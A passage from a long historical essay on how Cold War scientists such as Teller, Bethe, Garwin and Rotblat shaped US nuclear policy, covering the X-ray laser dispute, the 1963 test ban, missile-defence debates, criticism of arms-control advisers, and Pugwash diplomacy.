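Keyworth later told WGBH that the origins of SDI were "entirely in the President's mind". The order of events mostly supports him, although he had reasons to flatter Reagan and left out his own task force. Reagan was interested in missile defence long before Teller met him in the Oval Office, and the small group who wrote the speech consulted almost no scientists. Teller probably helped by spending years making the idea respectable among conservatives and military officers, but he does not seem to have caused the decision.

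Teller did not get the programme he wanted. In June 1985, before another meeting between Teller and Reagan, Keyworth warned the White House chief of staff about "rather startling claims" for Excalibur (*Memorandum From the Science Advisor to the President*, 1985). He wrote that the administration had deliberately avoided drawing attention to the laser within SDI, partly because it was nuclear and partly because it could be used in a first strike. He wanted the Energy Department to fund it separately, as a hedge against Soviet research. Keyworth seems to have been trying to stop Teller from selling the president on a device that might not work. That is a simpler reading than History News Network's, which treats the memorandum as evidence that SDI was a cover for Excalibur.

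### The dispute over the laser's results

Roy Woodruff, who was responsible for the X-ray laser at Livermore, thought that Teller and his younger colleague Lowell Wood were misleading the government. In December 1983 Teller wrote to Keyworth that three measurements from a nuclear test were in "essentially quantitative agreement" with predictions, and that the laser was ready for engineering. A year later he wrote to the arms negotiator Paul Nitze about Super-Excalibur, a more powerful version that then existed mainly as a theory. He said that a single laser the size of an executive desk "could potentially shoot down the entire Soviet land-based missile force".

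Woodruff drafted corrections to both letters. He wanted to write to Nitze that such a weapon was "Not impossible, but very unlikely". Roger Batzel, Livermore's director, preferred that he not send them. Woodruff resigned his post in October 1985 and later filed a grievance. He said the laboratory had reduced him to entry-level status after he resigned, according to Los Angeles Times' *Congress Probes Report That Teller Gave Misleading ‘Star Wars’ Data*, and the University of California, which ran Livermore, agreed to give him a suitable job again.

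Congress's auditors, the General Accounting Office (GAO), investigated, and their report, *Strategic Defense Initiative Program* (1988), did not clearly support either side. Woodruff and other managers had made claims similar to most of the ones he objected to. In January 1984 he had told Keyworth and others that two of the three measurements were in "excellent quantitative agreement with predictions". He had also briefed Nitze in person for about two hours. But Wood had briefed the director of the CIA in 1985 using test results that Livermore soon found to be wrong, and Woodruff could not get a meeting to give his own view.

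GAO compared Teller's statements with the laboratory's official ones and did not try to determine whether the official ones were correct. Its finding that Teller's optimism was close to Livermore's official position on most points is a weak defence if that position was itself too optimistic. John Foster, one of the Energy Department's two earlier investigators, had helped to found Livermore and had directed it. He reported that the officials concerned did not feel misled. A congressman called GAO's report biased and asked for a retraction, but GAO refused, according to The Scientist's *National Lab Briefs* (1989).

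The exaggerations probably affected funding more than strategy. The Los Angeles Times (1987) reported that promising accounts of the laser had helped Livermore win more federal money for laser research. But further tests went badly. The government cut the laser's budget sharply in 1988 and cancelled its last planned test in 1992, according to A Medley of Potpourri's *Project Excalibur* (2019).

### How much was selection?

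Officials had usually made up their minds before these scientists advised them. Gardner already wanted the missile, Strauss wanted to continue testing, and Reagan wanted a defence against missiles. Eisenhower told Rabi in 1957 that he had always felt delay on the hydrogen bomb could have been fatal, so Teller did not have to persuade him of that. Officials also treated doubters differently from supporters. Strauss did not pursue Bradbury's warning, but he brought Teller to the Oval Office.

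The same men lost when the government wanted something else, and these defeats are even better evidence. Despite his reputation, Lawrence could not save his accelerator once uranium became plentiful. In August 1963 Teller told senators that a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water would endanger the country, particularly by preventing work on missile defence. Foster, then Livermore's director, also described its military disadvantages to them. Brown, who had moved from Livermore to the Pentagon, supported the treaty, as did Bradbury. The Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19.

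Teller was as expert and as famous in 1963 as he had been in 1957, and he was able to make his full case in public. But this time the president wanted the test ban treaty and could call on equally qualified weapons scientists who favoured it. The rivalry between laboratories that had once helped Teller now worked against him. The laboratories still did well, because Kennedy won the Joint Chiefs' support by promising a vigorous programme of underground tests and continued funding for weapons research. The United States conducted more nuclear tests after the treaty than before it.

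Selection explains only part of the scientists' influence, because officials can choose only among the options they are given, and Livermore's scientists created some new ones. If the Navy had waited for Los Alamos to design the Polaris warhead, it might have had to accept a weaker one or a later date. Livermore's scientists changed policy here by building a more capable weapon. Their advice about whether to have such weapons seems to have mattered much less.

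### Teller's defence and York's change of mind

Teller believed that scientists should find out what was possible and let elected leaders decide whether to use it. He also thought that treaties favoured dictatorships because, he told WGBH, a closed society could cheat while an open one would keep its promises. He argued that even an imperfect defence could prevent an attack by making its success doubtful enough. On this view, the weapons scientists were making the world safer, and their critics were wrong to think that only arms control could do so.

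The worry about cheating was reasonable, since the Soviet Union secretly kept a huge biological weapons programme after signing the treaty that banned such weapons. But Teller also called the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles "terrible" on its own, and the Soviet Union destroyed more than 1,800 missiles under it while American inspectors watched. He also spent much of his career lobbying politicians, despite his belief that scientists should leave decisions to them.

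York did similar work but came to the opposite conclusion. He moved to Washington in 1958, and Teller complained that within two weeks York had changed his mind about what Livermore should try to do. York now had to compare the laboratories' proposals with everything else the Pentagon wanted, and he saw how often the services asked for weapons they did not need. In 1964 he and Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's former science adviser, argued in *Scientific American* that both superpowers were gaining military power and losing security, and that no new technology would solve the problem.

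In 1979 York became President Carter's chief negotiator for a treaty to ban all nuclear tests, including those underground. The year before, in June 1978, Batzel and Harold Agnew, Bradbury's successor at Los Alamos, had told Carter that the country could not be sure of its weapons without testing them. Agnew later claimed that they had changed Carter's mind. He may have overstated their influence, since the Joint Chiefs and many senators also opposed a ban, but Carter did retreat from a permanent one, and York's negotiations produced no treaty.

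## Presidential science advice, the test ban and its critics

### A committee in the White House

In October 1957 Rabi told Eisenhower that accepting Teller's and Lawrence's views had been a mistake. He had already proposed a remedy at a meeting on 15 October, eleven days after the launch of Sputnik, when he and a little-used committee of government science advisers suggested that the president needed a scientific adviser of his own. In November Eisenhower appointed James Killian, the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to the post and moved the committee into the White House as the President's Science Advisory Committee (PSAC).

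Three years after the AEC ruled against Oppenheimer, several of his wartime colleagues were advising the president again. Rabi, Bethe and Bacher sat on the committee. George Kistiakowsky, a chemist who had led explosives work at Los Alamos, succeeded Killian as science adviser in 1959.

PSAC had advantages that Oppenheimer's committee at the AEC had lacked. Killian could see the president without going through a department, and he attended meetings of the National Security Council. His small staff recruited panels of outside specialists with security clearances to examine particular weapons or claims. But the committee depended above all on Eisenhower, a retired general who distrusted the armed services' requests for money and wanted a second opinion on them.

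He had reason to want one on the AEC's claims too. In September 1957 the AEC exploded a small bomb, Rainier, in a tunnel in Nevada. The following March it announced that no seismograph more than 250 miles away had detected the explosion. In fact a station in Alaska, about 2,300 miles away, had recorded it, and the AEC had to issue a correction. The error mattered because the government was then trying to decide whether it could police a ban on nuclear tests.

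### Bethe's panel and the Geneva experts

In January 1958 the National Security Council asked for a study of whether the United States could detect secret Soviet nuclear tests and what each side would lose by ending its own tests. Killian assigned it to a panel under Bethe, with members from the AEC, the Pentagon, the CIA and both weapons laboratories.

An explosion in the air can be detected by its sound waves, radio pulse and radioactive debris. A well-buried one may leave only seismic waves, which look much like an earthquake's. The best way to tell them apart was by the direction in which the ground first moved. An explosion pushes outwards on all sides, so every seismograph should record a push. In an earthquake, two masses of rock slide past each other, so some stations record a push and others a pull. A clear pull therefore rules out a bomb. But if the signal is weak, background noise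 hides the first movement, and someone may have to visit the site to find out what happened.

The panel reported at the end of March that a network with stations inside the Soviet Union could detect most tests, though it might miss small underground ones. It did not recommend for or against a ban. PSAC considered that question in April and concluded that stopping tests would favour the United States, because it was ahead. Eisenhower then proposed that scientists from both sides study detection before their governments negotiated, and Khrushchev agreed.

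The Conference of Experts met in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August 1958. The American delegates, James Fisk of Bell Laboratories, Bacher and Lawrence, were all scientists, while the Soviet delegation also included a senior diplomat. The experts agreed on a worldwide monitoring network of 160 to 170 posts on land and about ten ships. They expected it to identify most underground explosions down to five kilotons, about a third of the Hiroshima bomb's power, leaving 20 to 100 suspicious events a year for inspectors to check.

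Eisenhower offered to suspend testing the day after the conference ended, and by early November the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had all stopped. The suspension is PSAC's best claim to influence, because the AEC and the Pentagon had told the president for years that nobody could police a ban, and he now had scientists of equal standing who told him otherwise. But he was also under diplomatic pressure, since the Soviet Union had announced its own suspension in March and Dulles wanted to answer it.

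### The dispute over underground tests

The experts had only one underground explosion to work from, Rainier. In October 1958 the AEC set off several more in Nevada, and their seismic signals were weaker than expected. The estimates kept changing for the next four years.

| Date | Source of the estimate | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| August 1958 | Conference of Experts | The network can identify most underground explosions of five kilotons or more |
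| January 1959 | New Nevada tests | The same network is reliable only down to about 20 kilotons |
| March 1959 | A panel under the physicist Lloyd Berkner, set up by Killian | Better instruments could recover much of the loss |
| 1959 | Albert Latter, a physicist at RAND | An explosion in a huge underground cavity might produce a signal up to 300 times weaker |
| July 1962 | Vela, a Pentagon research programme that followed from Berkner's panel | The Soviet Union has far fewer confusing earthquakes than the Americans had assumed |

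Bethe checked Latter's theory, found it correct, and had to explain it to Soviet scientists in Geneva late in 1959. This embarrassed him because he was in effect telling them that his government thought the Soviets might secretly dig an enormous hole in order to cheat. A small test in a Mississippi salt cavity in 1966 reduced the signal by a factor of about 70, so the method worked, though less well than Latter had predicted.

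Opponents of a ban, including Teller, feared Soviet cheating. Supporters replied that a cheater would risk exposure for a few small tests of little value. Seismology could narrow this disagreement but not settle it, because the two sides differed on how much risk of cheating to accept. Eisenhower had tied the negotiations to technical estimates by sending the experts first, and opponents could treat every correction to those estimates as proof that a ban was unsound.

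In 1960 the United States and the Soviet Union came close to a treaty that would have exempted small underground tests, but the talks stalled after the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane in May. The Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961, and the United States followed two weeks later. By early 1963 the main obstacle was the number of inspections in each country. The Americans had lowered their demand from 20 a year to seven, but Khrushchev would allow only two or three. He thought American representatives had told Soviet ones that this would be enough, which the Americans denied.

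### What the 1963 treaty stopped

In July 1963 American, British and Soviet negotiators dropped underground tests from the agreement, which removed the need for inspectors. The Partial Test Ban Treaty, signed in Moscow on 5 August, banned nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It also banned any other nuclear explosion that spread radioactive debris beyond the borders of the country responsible.

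The treaty ended most of the fallout. The three countries had exploded more than a hundred bombs in the atmosphere in 1962 alone, and they never tested there again. France and China refused to sign, and China continued testing in the atmosphere until 1980. The treaty did not limit making, owning or using nuclear weapons, and the laboratories moved their tests underground. By 1992 the United States had detonated more than 1,000 bombs, according to Nautilus' *Science Is the New Nuclear Deterrent*. The superpowers did not limit the size of underground tests until 1974, when they agreed on a maximum of 150 kilotons.

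It is harder to say how much of this the scientists brought about. Prager and Córdova Carrizales (2026), in *Does nuclear stockpile stewardship’s science diminish global security?*, attribute the treaties of 1963 and 1974 to public concern about fallout and the arms race. In April 1959, Eisenhower had offered Khrushchev a ban on atmospheric tests alone, which Khrushchev rejected. The influence of American scientists therefore does not explain why an agreement became possible in 1963. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, which frightened both Kennedy and Khrushchev, and the Soviet Union's quarrel with China probably explain more.

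PSAC had earlier made a test ban a serious option inside the government, and by 1963 Kennedy could tell senators with some confidence that American instruments would detect a violation. Bethe, Kistiakowsky and Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, had wanted to end underground tests too, but the treaty banned only the tests that the weapons laboratories could most easily give up.

### Advisers against missile defence

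PSAC had its longest run of success in opposing missile defence. Advisers and officials inside the executive branch blocked Nike-Zeus and Nike-X, two systems proposed after Sputnik, according to *Stopping Sentinel*, a chapter in a 1974 book by the physicists Joel Primack and Frank von Hippel. Nike-Zeus would have fired nuclear-armed interceptors at incoming warheads, but an attacker could have overwhelmed it with cheap decoys. Eisenhower and Kennedy both refused to deploy it.

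The science advisers' run of influence ended under Lyndon Johnson. In January 1967 his Defense Secretary, Robert McNamara, brought the current and former presidential science advisers to meet Johnson, and they told him that a missile defence against a Soviet attack would not work. That September McNamara announced Sentinel, a lighter system meant to stop a future Chinese attack. The Joint Chiefs and Congress wanted a missile defence and Johnson was facing an election, and the scientists could not change those pressures despite their excellent access to him.

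Some of them then took the argument to the public. In March 1968 Bethe and Richard Garwin published an article in *Scientific American* on how an attacker could get past the defence using decoys, clouds of metal chaff, and nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere that would blind the defender's radars. Garwin, a physicist at IBM and a PSAC member in the 1960s, had turned Teller and Ulam's idea into the design of the first hydrogen device when he was 23. By 1969 the system's opponents included four former presidential science advisers (Killian, Kistiakowsky, Wiesner and Donald Hornig) as well as Bethe and York, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Operations Research Society of America (ORSA) Goes Political* (1971).

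Scientists with no position in Washington may have done more to stop Sentinel. *Stopping Sentinel* describes a group at the University of Washington that checked the announced missile sites and found that at least seven of the first ten were very close to population centres. Residents who had not followed the technical debate over radar blackout objected to having nuclear warheads near their homes. In March 1969 Nixon replaced Sentinel with Safeguard, which would mostly protect missile silos in thinly populated states. That August the vice president broke a tie in the Senate to save Safeguard. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting missile defences to two sites each.

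### The airliner and the end of PSAC

Garwin also opposed the supersonic transport, an airliner that Boeing was developing with federal money. In 1969 he chaired a White House panel that advised the government to stop paying for it. The White House kept his report secret and continued to support the aircraft. Garwin testified against the aircraft in Congress, relying on public information, and Congress ended the funding in March 1971. The administration released the report that summer, after citizens sued for it.

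Nixon had a reasonable complaint. A president who expects his advisers to campaign against him will tell them less and choose them more carefully for loyalty. But silence also does harm when officials misrepresent the advice, because an adviser who keeps quiet lends his reputation to a claim he knows is false. Primack and von Hippel's book *Advice and Dissent* describes how officials publicly misrepresented their confidential advisers' conclusions about Sentinel and Safeguard.

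In April 1969 Nixon blocked the appointment of Franklin Long, a chemist and former PSAC member, as director of the National Science Foundation because Long opposed the missile defence. Nixon apologised after scientists protested, but Long no longer wanted the job. In January 1973, soon after his re-election, Nixon abolished PSAC and the office that supported it. The White House described this as a staff reduction, but the public fights over missile defence and the airliner, and many scientists' opposition to the Vietnam War, were probably a large part of the reason.

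Congress had created the AEC's advisory committee by statute, so a president could ignore it but not abolish it. PSAC existed because Eisenhower had wanted it, so Nixon could end it without a hearing or charges. By then it had little influence left, since presidents had come to rely more on the National Security Council's staff and the Pentagon's own analysts.

### Wilson's case against the advisers

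Physicists have usually told this history as one of honest experts restraining the military. *Hans in War and Peace* (Garwin and Gottfried, 2005) describes Bethe as a man who designed bombs and later warned presidents and the public about them. Physics Today's *Remembering Richard Garwin, physicist and science adviser* praises Garwin's willingness to go public when he thought the government was ignoring the evidence. Near the end of his life, Eisenhower told Killian that his PSAC scientists were one of the few groups in Washington who had come to help the country and not themselves.

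The historian of science Benjamin Wilson thinks this story is largely a myth. In *Strange Stability* (2025) he argues that the advisers depended on the weapons business and that their theory of arms control protected it. The theory's central idea was strategic stability, a condition in which neither side would strike first, even in a crisis or after a false alarm. To achieve it, the advisers thought each country should put its missiles in hardened silos and submarines so that it could always retaliate.

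Wilson sets out his main evidence in the Harvard Gazette's *Cold War arms-control pioneers perhaps weren’t peacemakers we thought they were*. American strategists wanted to protect their retaliatory weapons before they had a theory of stability, so the policy cannot have come from the theory. They then applied the theory inconsistently, often to justify what they already preferred. They also used it against disarmament, arguing that in a world without nuclear weapons the first country to rearm would gain a dangerous advantage. Wilson notes how well this suited the research organisations the advisers represented, and calls them "R&D elites" because they always argued for more research and development.

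The word "stability" had no settled meaning at first. CISAC's *Disarmament, Arms Control, and Stability*, the summary of a talk by Wilson, describes a rival version that Wiesner, a control engineer, put forward in the late 1950s. He wanted comprehensive agreements that would keep correcting the arms race over time, as a thermostat corrects temperature. The version that prevailed, a static balance between well-protected arsenals, was much easier to combine with building new weapons.

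Bethe is Wilson's main example. In *Hans Bethe, Nuclear Model* (2018), a conference abstract, Wilson reports that Bethe urged restraint in public while working as a highly paid consultant to companies developing missile defences, and that he also worked on ways to defeat such defences. Matias reports in *Strange Stability* (2026), a sympathetic reader's account of the book, that Bethe and Garwin's draft of the *Scientific American* article supported the system until the magazine's editors talked them into opposing it. Matias quotes Wilson's term for the advisers' general position, the "doctrine of development without deployment", which meant they could oppose putting a weapon into service while recommending that the government keep paying for research on it.

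Wilson and Matias both see a resemblance to AI. Wilson suspects that some of the most influential R&D elites now come from Silicon Valley, and Matias suspects that companies can define "safety" and "alignment" to suit their purposes, as the arms controllers did with "stability".

### The replies

In January 2026 Wilson took his case against Bethe and Garwin to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, which then published four replies. One critic, von Hippel, had worked with both Bethe and Garwin, and another, Tom Garwin, is Garwin's son. Barton Bernstein, a historian who had also studied the decision to bomb Japan, wrote the most detailed reply on the documents. In *Responsibility in scholarship*, Bernstein (2026) disputes Wilson's reading of several of them.

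- In 1960 PSAC wrote of Nike-Zeus that there "may be valid arguments", and Wilson dropped the "may be".
- Wilson says that Bethe recommended $335 million for missile defence that year. Bernstein finds the letter ambiguous and thinks Bethe may have been endorsing a cut of $63 million.
- In 1965 a PSAC panel recommended further design and research. Wilson reports this but leaves out the panel's early warning that deployment might be "to the long-term net disadvantage of the United States".
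- Wilson admits that it is hard to say why Bethe and Garwin accepted the magazine's changes, yet concludes that they "seem to have calculated" that they could oppose the Pentagon and remain insiders.

Bernstein's best evidence is a letter Garwin sent to every senator in July 1969. Garwin attacked Safeguard in detail and said on the first page that he had contributed to the concepts behind it. Bernstein also knows of no sign that Garwin consulted for an outside defence contractor after about 1952, so the charge of concealment looks weak against Garwin. It is stronger against Bethe. Bernstein defends Bethe's integrity and says he openly acknowledged advising the government, but does not deny that contractors paid him.

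Wilson's general argument does not depend on whether either man was honest. A panel that sincerely doubted a weapon could still recommend more research on it as a compromise, which is how Bernstein reads the 1965 report. The laboratories would still get their money. Officials may also have preferred advisers who accepted nuclear weapons in principle to those who wanted to abolish them. Such selection could have narrowed the debate without corrupting anyone.

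The test ban is the hardest case to reconcile with Wilson's claim that the advisers always wanted more weapons research. Bethe, Kistiakowsky and Wiesner worked for years towards a ban on all tests, which would have hurt the laboratories far more than the 1963 treaty did, and Teller opposed them. The advisers probably did not keep disarmament off the agenda either, since neither superpower was willing to give up its weapons. The physics in the *Scientific American* article was sound whoever was paying Bethe, because his consulting work had no bearing on whether decoys could fool a radar.

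But technical experts could argue more freely than the favourable account suggests. Wiesner admitted in 1969, in Time's *The ABM*, that the data on both attacking missiles and the defence were poor, so he and others would pick plausible numbers and "use them to make whatever point serves our purpose."

Researchers may not know for some time how much Bethe earned from contractors or whether it affected his advice. Wilson relied heavily on Bethe's papers, which, according to Bernstein, the government has since closed to researchers on national security grounds.

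## Pugwash and scientists' contacts across the blocs

Joseph Rotblat, who had left the Manhattan Project before it produced a bomb, tried to restrain the arms race by getting Western and Soviet scientists to talk to each other, while Bethe and his colleagues tried to do so by advising the American government. Rotblat helped found the Pugwash Conferences, which began in 1957 and still meet.

### Why Rotblat left Los Alamos

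Rotblat joined the Manhattan Project because he feared a German bomb. *Rotblat Account*, an essay he wrote forty years later that the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History has excerpted, describes a dinner in March 1944 at which Groves remarked that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. Thousands of Russians were then dying every day in the war against Germany, and Rotblat felt that he was betraying an ally. Bohr told him that he feared an arms race. Late in 1944, when it became clear that Germany had given up its bomb project, Rotblat asked to leave.

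Security officers then produced a thick dossier claiming that Rotblat planned to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. He easily refuted it, but the head of intelligence still forbade him to tell anyone why he was leaving. He had to say he was worried about his wife in Poland. His colleagues did not know that he was leaving in protest, so his departure had no effect on them at the time.

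Holdren, in *Joseph Rotblat (1908-2005)*, calls Rotblat the only scientist to leave the Manhattan Project on moral grounds. Some of those who stayed told Rotblat that they wanted to see whether the bomb would work, and would join the debate about its use after the test. That was too late, because the Interim Committee had already recommended, six weeks before the test, that the bomb be used. Others stayed because they thought the bomb would save American lives, or because they feared for their careers.

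Rotblat returned to Britain and spent the rest of his academic career in medical physics. He also helped set up an association of atomic scientists and organised the Atom Train, a travelling exhibition on nuclear energy. Through this work he met the philosopher Bertrand Russell.

### The manifesto and the first meeting

In March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific was much more powerful than expected. Fallout sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat and killed one crew member. Russell drafted a warning about the new weapon and sent it to Einstein. According to Physics Today's *The Early Days of Pugwash*, Russell heard that Einstein had died while he was flying from Rome to Paris on 18 April 1955, and he feared the project would collapse, but a letter with Einstein's signature was waiting at his hotel.

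Russell published the Russell–Einstein Manifesto that July. Its eleven signers, including Rotblat, asked scientists to meet and assess the danger, and to "remember your humanity and forget the rest". Kraft, Nehring and Sachse (2018), in *The Pugwash Conferences and the Global Cold War*, note that only one signer, the Polish physicist Leopold Infeld, came from behind the Iron Curtain. The French physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie had worked closely with Russell on the text but also led a communist-dominated federation of scientists. Russell insisted that the planned conference have no connection with the federation.

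Cyrus Eaton, a Canadian-American steel magnate, offered to pay for the conference if the scientists held it at his estate in Pugwash, a fishing village in Nova Scotia. In July 1957, 22 scientists came from ten countries, including the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and China. Szilard, Rabinowitch and Rotblat all attended, so the Manhattan Project's dissenters had a large part in the meeting. In *The First Pugwash*, written that August, Szilard stressed the value of informal talk, in which a man could answer with a frown or a smile without saying anything.

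Eaton soon became a liability. He publicly attacked American foreign policy and in 1958 compared the FBI to the Gestapo on television, which made it easy for conservatives to call the conferences pro-Soviet. The organisers stopped relying on his money, and in October 1960 American members distanced themselves from him in a letter to the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* (Sachse 2020, *Patronage Impossible*). During the 1960s the host country's science academy usually paid instead, which in communist countries meant that the state paid.

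A small committee, with Rotblat as secretary, chose whom to invite. Participants attended as individuals, not as representatives of their governments. They talked in private, then published a statement of their general findings, and the committee sent the proceedings to heads of state. Privacy mattered most to the Soviet participants, who could depart slightly from the official position without being named in a newspaper. It also let Americans try out an idea without appearing to make an offer.

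### How a private meeting could change policy

Kraft and colleagues report that in about 1967 Rotblat called Pugwash an unofficial channel "through which ideas could be ventilated before they were taken up officially". Suppose a scientist has a proposal that his government does not want to make, perhaps because it would look weak if the other side refused. He discusses it with scientists from the other side and learns which parts they would reject. One of them passes it to a minister he knows at home. If the minister likes it, the minister's government announces it as its own.

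Researchers call such unofficial contacts Track II diplomacy. The influence of these contacts is hard to evaluate because a government has little reason to credit a foreign scientist for a change in its policy. This also makes it easy for participants to claim credit for something officials would have done anyway.

The political scientist Emanuel Adler explains arms control as the work of an epistemic community, a group of experts who share beliefs about how something works and what to do about it. Leaders had no experience of a war between two nuclear powers, so their expectations came from experts' theories. In Adler's account, American experts developed the theory of arms control at home, their government adopted it as a basis for negotiation, and the ideas then spread to the Soviet Union. The experts' most important success was therefore persuading their own government, and Pugwash was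 one of several routes by which their ideas reached Moscow.

*Unarmed Forces* (Evangelista, 1999) looks for influence on the Soviet side, using Russian archives and interviews with activists and policymakers. Its evidence is the best available but has large gaps. Notes of a conversation with Evangelista, in Russian Peace and Democracy's *Matthew Evangelista, 1994*, record that the Soviet archives contained less than one might hope.

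### Sealed seismic stations

In 1962 the test-ban talks were still stalled over inspections, partly because the Soviet government regarded foreign inspectors as spies. At a Pugwash meeting that year, American and Soviet scientists proposed "black boxes", sealed seismic instruments that would record tremors automatically. The seal would show any tampering, so no foreigner would have to be stationed with the instruments.

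British Pugwash (2025) credits the scientists with developing the idea of unmanned stations and says their meeting influenced the 1963 treaty. The first claim is too generous, since Berkner's panel had suggested such stations to the American government in 1959. The scientists' contribution was to get Soviet colleagues to endorse the idea. In December 1962, Khrushchev offered Kennedy three automatic stations on Soviet territory.

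The timing suggests that the Soviet scientists had some influence on the offer. But the Cuban missile crisis came between the meeting and Khrushchev's letter and gave him a much stronger reason to want an agreement. The stations might then have been a convenient way to offer something without admitting many inspectors. The Americans would not accept them as a substitute for inspections, and the stations became unnecessary once the treaty left out underground tests. The scientists may have helped change the Soviet negotiating position, but they probably did not bring about the treaty.

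Foreign instruments did reach the Soviet Union a generation later. In October 1985 the physicist Evgeny Velikhov, an adviser to the new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, met Frank von Hippel in Copenhagen. They were at a conference on the open world, an idea Bohr had failed to persuade Roosevelt and Churchill to accept in 1944. Velikhov told von Hippel that the Soviet Union would let foreigners put seismometers around its main test site, according to Cochran, who was then promoting such a project at the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group. American scientists set up the first station in 1986. Gorbachev had suspended Soviet tests two months before the Copenhagen meeting, so the scientists did not have to persuade him to want a ban, but they gave him a way to show that others could verify one.

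### Persuading Soviet scientists about missile defence

The better case for Pugwash's influence is the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited missile defences. The American scientists argued that if one country could shoot down some of its rival's missiles, the rival would build more of them. They also argued that defences would make a crisis more dangerous, because defences would work best against the few missiles that survived a first strike, so each side would gain by striking first.

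This theory of strategic stability, which Wilson criticises, sounded strange to many people in Moscow. At a Pugwash conference in Udaipur, India, in January 1964, the leading Soviet physicist Mikhail Millionshchikov argued for missile defence, according to British Pugwash. In conversations that year, American scientists told two senior Soviet colleagues, including Lev Artsimovich, who ran Soviet fusion research, that missile defences would fail against a determined enemy and feed the arms race. Von Hippel (1989), in *Arms Control Physics*, reports that the Americans proposed a treaty to limit the systems, eight years before the two governments signed one.

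*The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile*, a case study by Rani published on the Effective Altruism Forum, tests Evangelista's account of what happened next. The table lists the steps, mostly from Rani's study.

| Step | Evidence for it | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| American scientists came to oppose missile defence | Their own arguments at the time | They reached this view independently of Pugwash |
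| They persuaded Soviet scientists | Two Americans thought informal meetings in 1964 had changed the mind of the Soviet delegation's head. At a 1967 conference a leading Soviet scientist argued for limits against a military official from his own side | The account of 1964 rests on the memory of the people who did the persuading |
| Soviet scientists told their leaders | They had personal connections to the leadership. Soviet officials attended a meeting of a US–Soviet study group in December 1967 | Very little evidence survives of scientists appealing to leaders directly |
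| The leaders agreed to limits because of this | Soviet officials used the strategic argument in public and in private | They may have used it only because the Americans liked it |

Rani finds strong evidence that the meetings changed Soviet scientists' minds, but only weak evidence that those scientists persuaded their government. The first finding seems right, even allowing for faulty memories. In 1957 American and Soviet scientists had almost no other way to discuss nuclear policy with each other, and the conferences led to the private meetings where much of the persuasion happened. In person, an American could explain why limits would be good for the Soviet Union, and could return to the subject six months later. Soviet physicists could also read the argument in American magazines, but those articles discussed what was good for the United States.

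The last two steps are much harder to judge. At a summit in Glassboro, New Jersey, in June 1967, Soviet prime minister Alexei Kosygin angrily rejected McNamara's case against missile defence. Three years after the talks with Artsimovich, the Soviet government either had not heard its scientists' new opinion or did not share it. The summit also complicates the rival explanation that Soviet leaders learned the argument from American officials, because McNamara did not convince Kosygin.

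By the time serious negotiations began in 1969, Soviet leaders had other reasons to accept limits. They wanted an arms agreement to improve relations with the United States. Their own missile defence projects had also gone badly, and they may have concluded that no useful system was possible, in which case they would give up almost nothing by signing a treaty. Rani thinks it about equally likely that they had given up on the technology or that they were still hopeful about it. The scientists' warnings would have been crucial only if they were still hopeful. This puts the chance that Pugwash made the difference somewhat below a half, since American officials were by then making the same argument in the negotiations.

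Even that chance would be impressive for a few inexpensive conferences. But the treaty did less than its supporters had hoped. Neither country was close to building a defence against a full attack by the other, and the Soviet warhead stockpile kept growing quickly after 1972. Rani thinks the treaty had little direct effect on the arms race and did more good by improving relations and making later agreements easier to negotiate. The United States withdrew from it in 2002.

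### State-approved delegates and useful channels

The Soviet government decided which of its scientists could attend Pugwash, monitored what they said and hoped to use the meetings for propaganda. One participant worked for the KGB. In 1971 the political scientist Lawrence Scheinman doubted that Pugwash always qualified as a non-governmental organisation, since the communist countries sent official delegations.

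State approval made the Soviet delegates less independent but more useful. A dissident would have spoken more freely at Pugwash, but nobody in the Kremlin would have listened to him afterwards. In a centralised state an adviser had to convince only a few people, provided he could reach them. *The paradox of state strength* (Evangelista, 1995) finds support for this in later Soviet history. In the 1980s Soviet scientists and their foreign colleagues had considerable success in changing policy on nuclear testing and missile defence. After 1989 the state loosened its control, and they could promote their views more freely but were less able to get them adopted.

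Western officials who had considered Pugwash politically unreliable in the 1950s gradually came to see it as a useful channel, according to Kraft and colleagues, although some suspicion remained. Jerome Wiesner attended the Moscow conference at the end of 1960, weeks before he became Kennedy's science adviser. An American with such access could take Soviet ideas to the White House, but he could also report on what Soviet scientists were thinking. Historians have found that intelligence gathering was part of other scientific exchanges of the period.

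The scientists' influence is hard to judge because governments tolerated the meetings when they found them useful, and leaders listened to their scientists most when they already wanted an agreement. The treaties of 1963 and 1972 suited both superpowers for reasons that had little to do with Pugwash. The scientists could still matter, because two governments can both want a deal and fail to agree on one. They probably influenced the timing and content of agreements more than whether the superpowers wanted them.

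The Pugwash conferences only partly support the argument that people must build a technology to influence its use. Szilard and Rotblat had standing because of their wartime work, and Rotblat had learned about the hydrogen bomb through it years before the public knew much about the weapon. But Rotblat had stopped building weapons in 1944, and Russell never built any. Soviet officials cared more about whether an American visitor knew people in Washington than about whether the visitor had built weapons.

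### The Nobel Prize and Pugwash today

In 1995 Rotblat and Pugwash shared the Nobel Peace Prize for their efforts "to diminish the part played by nuclear arms ...". The prize is good evidence of their reputation but weaker evidence of their influence, since the committee honoured their efforts and did not have to establish which treaties they had caused. Rotblat was modest about what he had learned, writing that because he was not an absolute pacifist, he could not guarantee that he would behave differently if the situation of the 1940s arose again.

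By September 2002 Pugwash had held more than 275 conferences, symposia and workshops, according to the Nobel Prize website's *Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs*. It still works mainly through off-the-record meetings of people who attend as individuals, as Rethinking Security's *Pugwash Dialogue Across Divides* (2025) describes. It now covers chemical and biological weapons and regional conflicts as well as nuclear arms. It also continues to address the public. In June 2026 it helped hold a workshop in Stockholm on what a nuclear war would do, and in November it published the papers as *The Effects of a Nuclear War* (2026).

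## Explanations of when the scientists' influence held

Governments listened to the Pugwash scientists mostly when they already wanted an agreement. The same may be true of the other channels, but scientists may instead have failed because they lacked authority, political skill or allies, or because officials could find other experts. The table compares seven episodes on the points relevant to these explanations.

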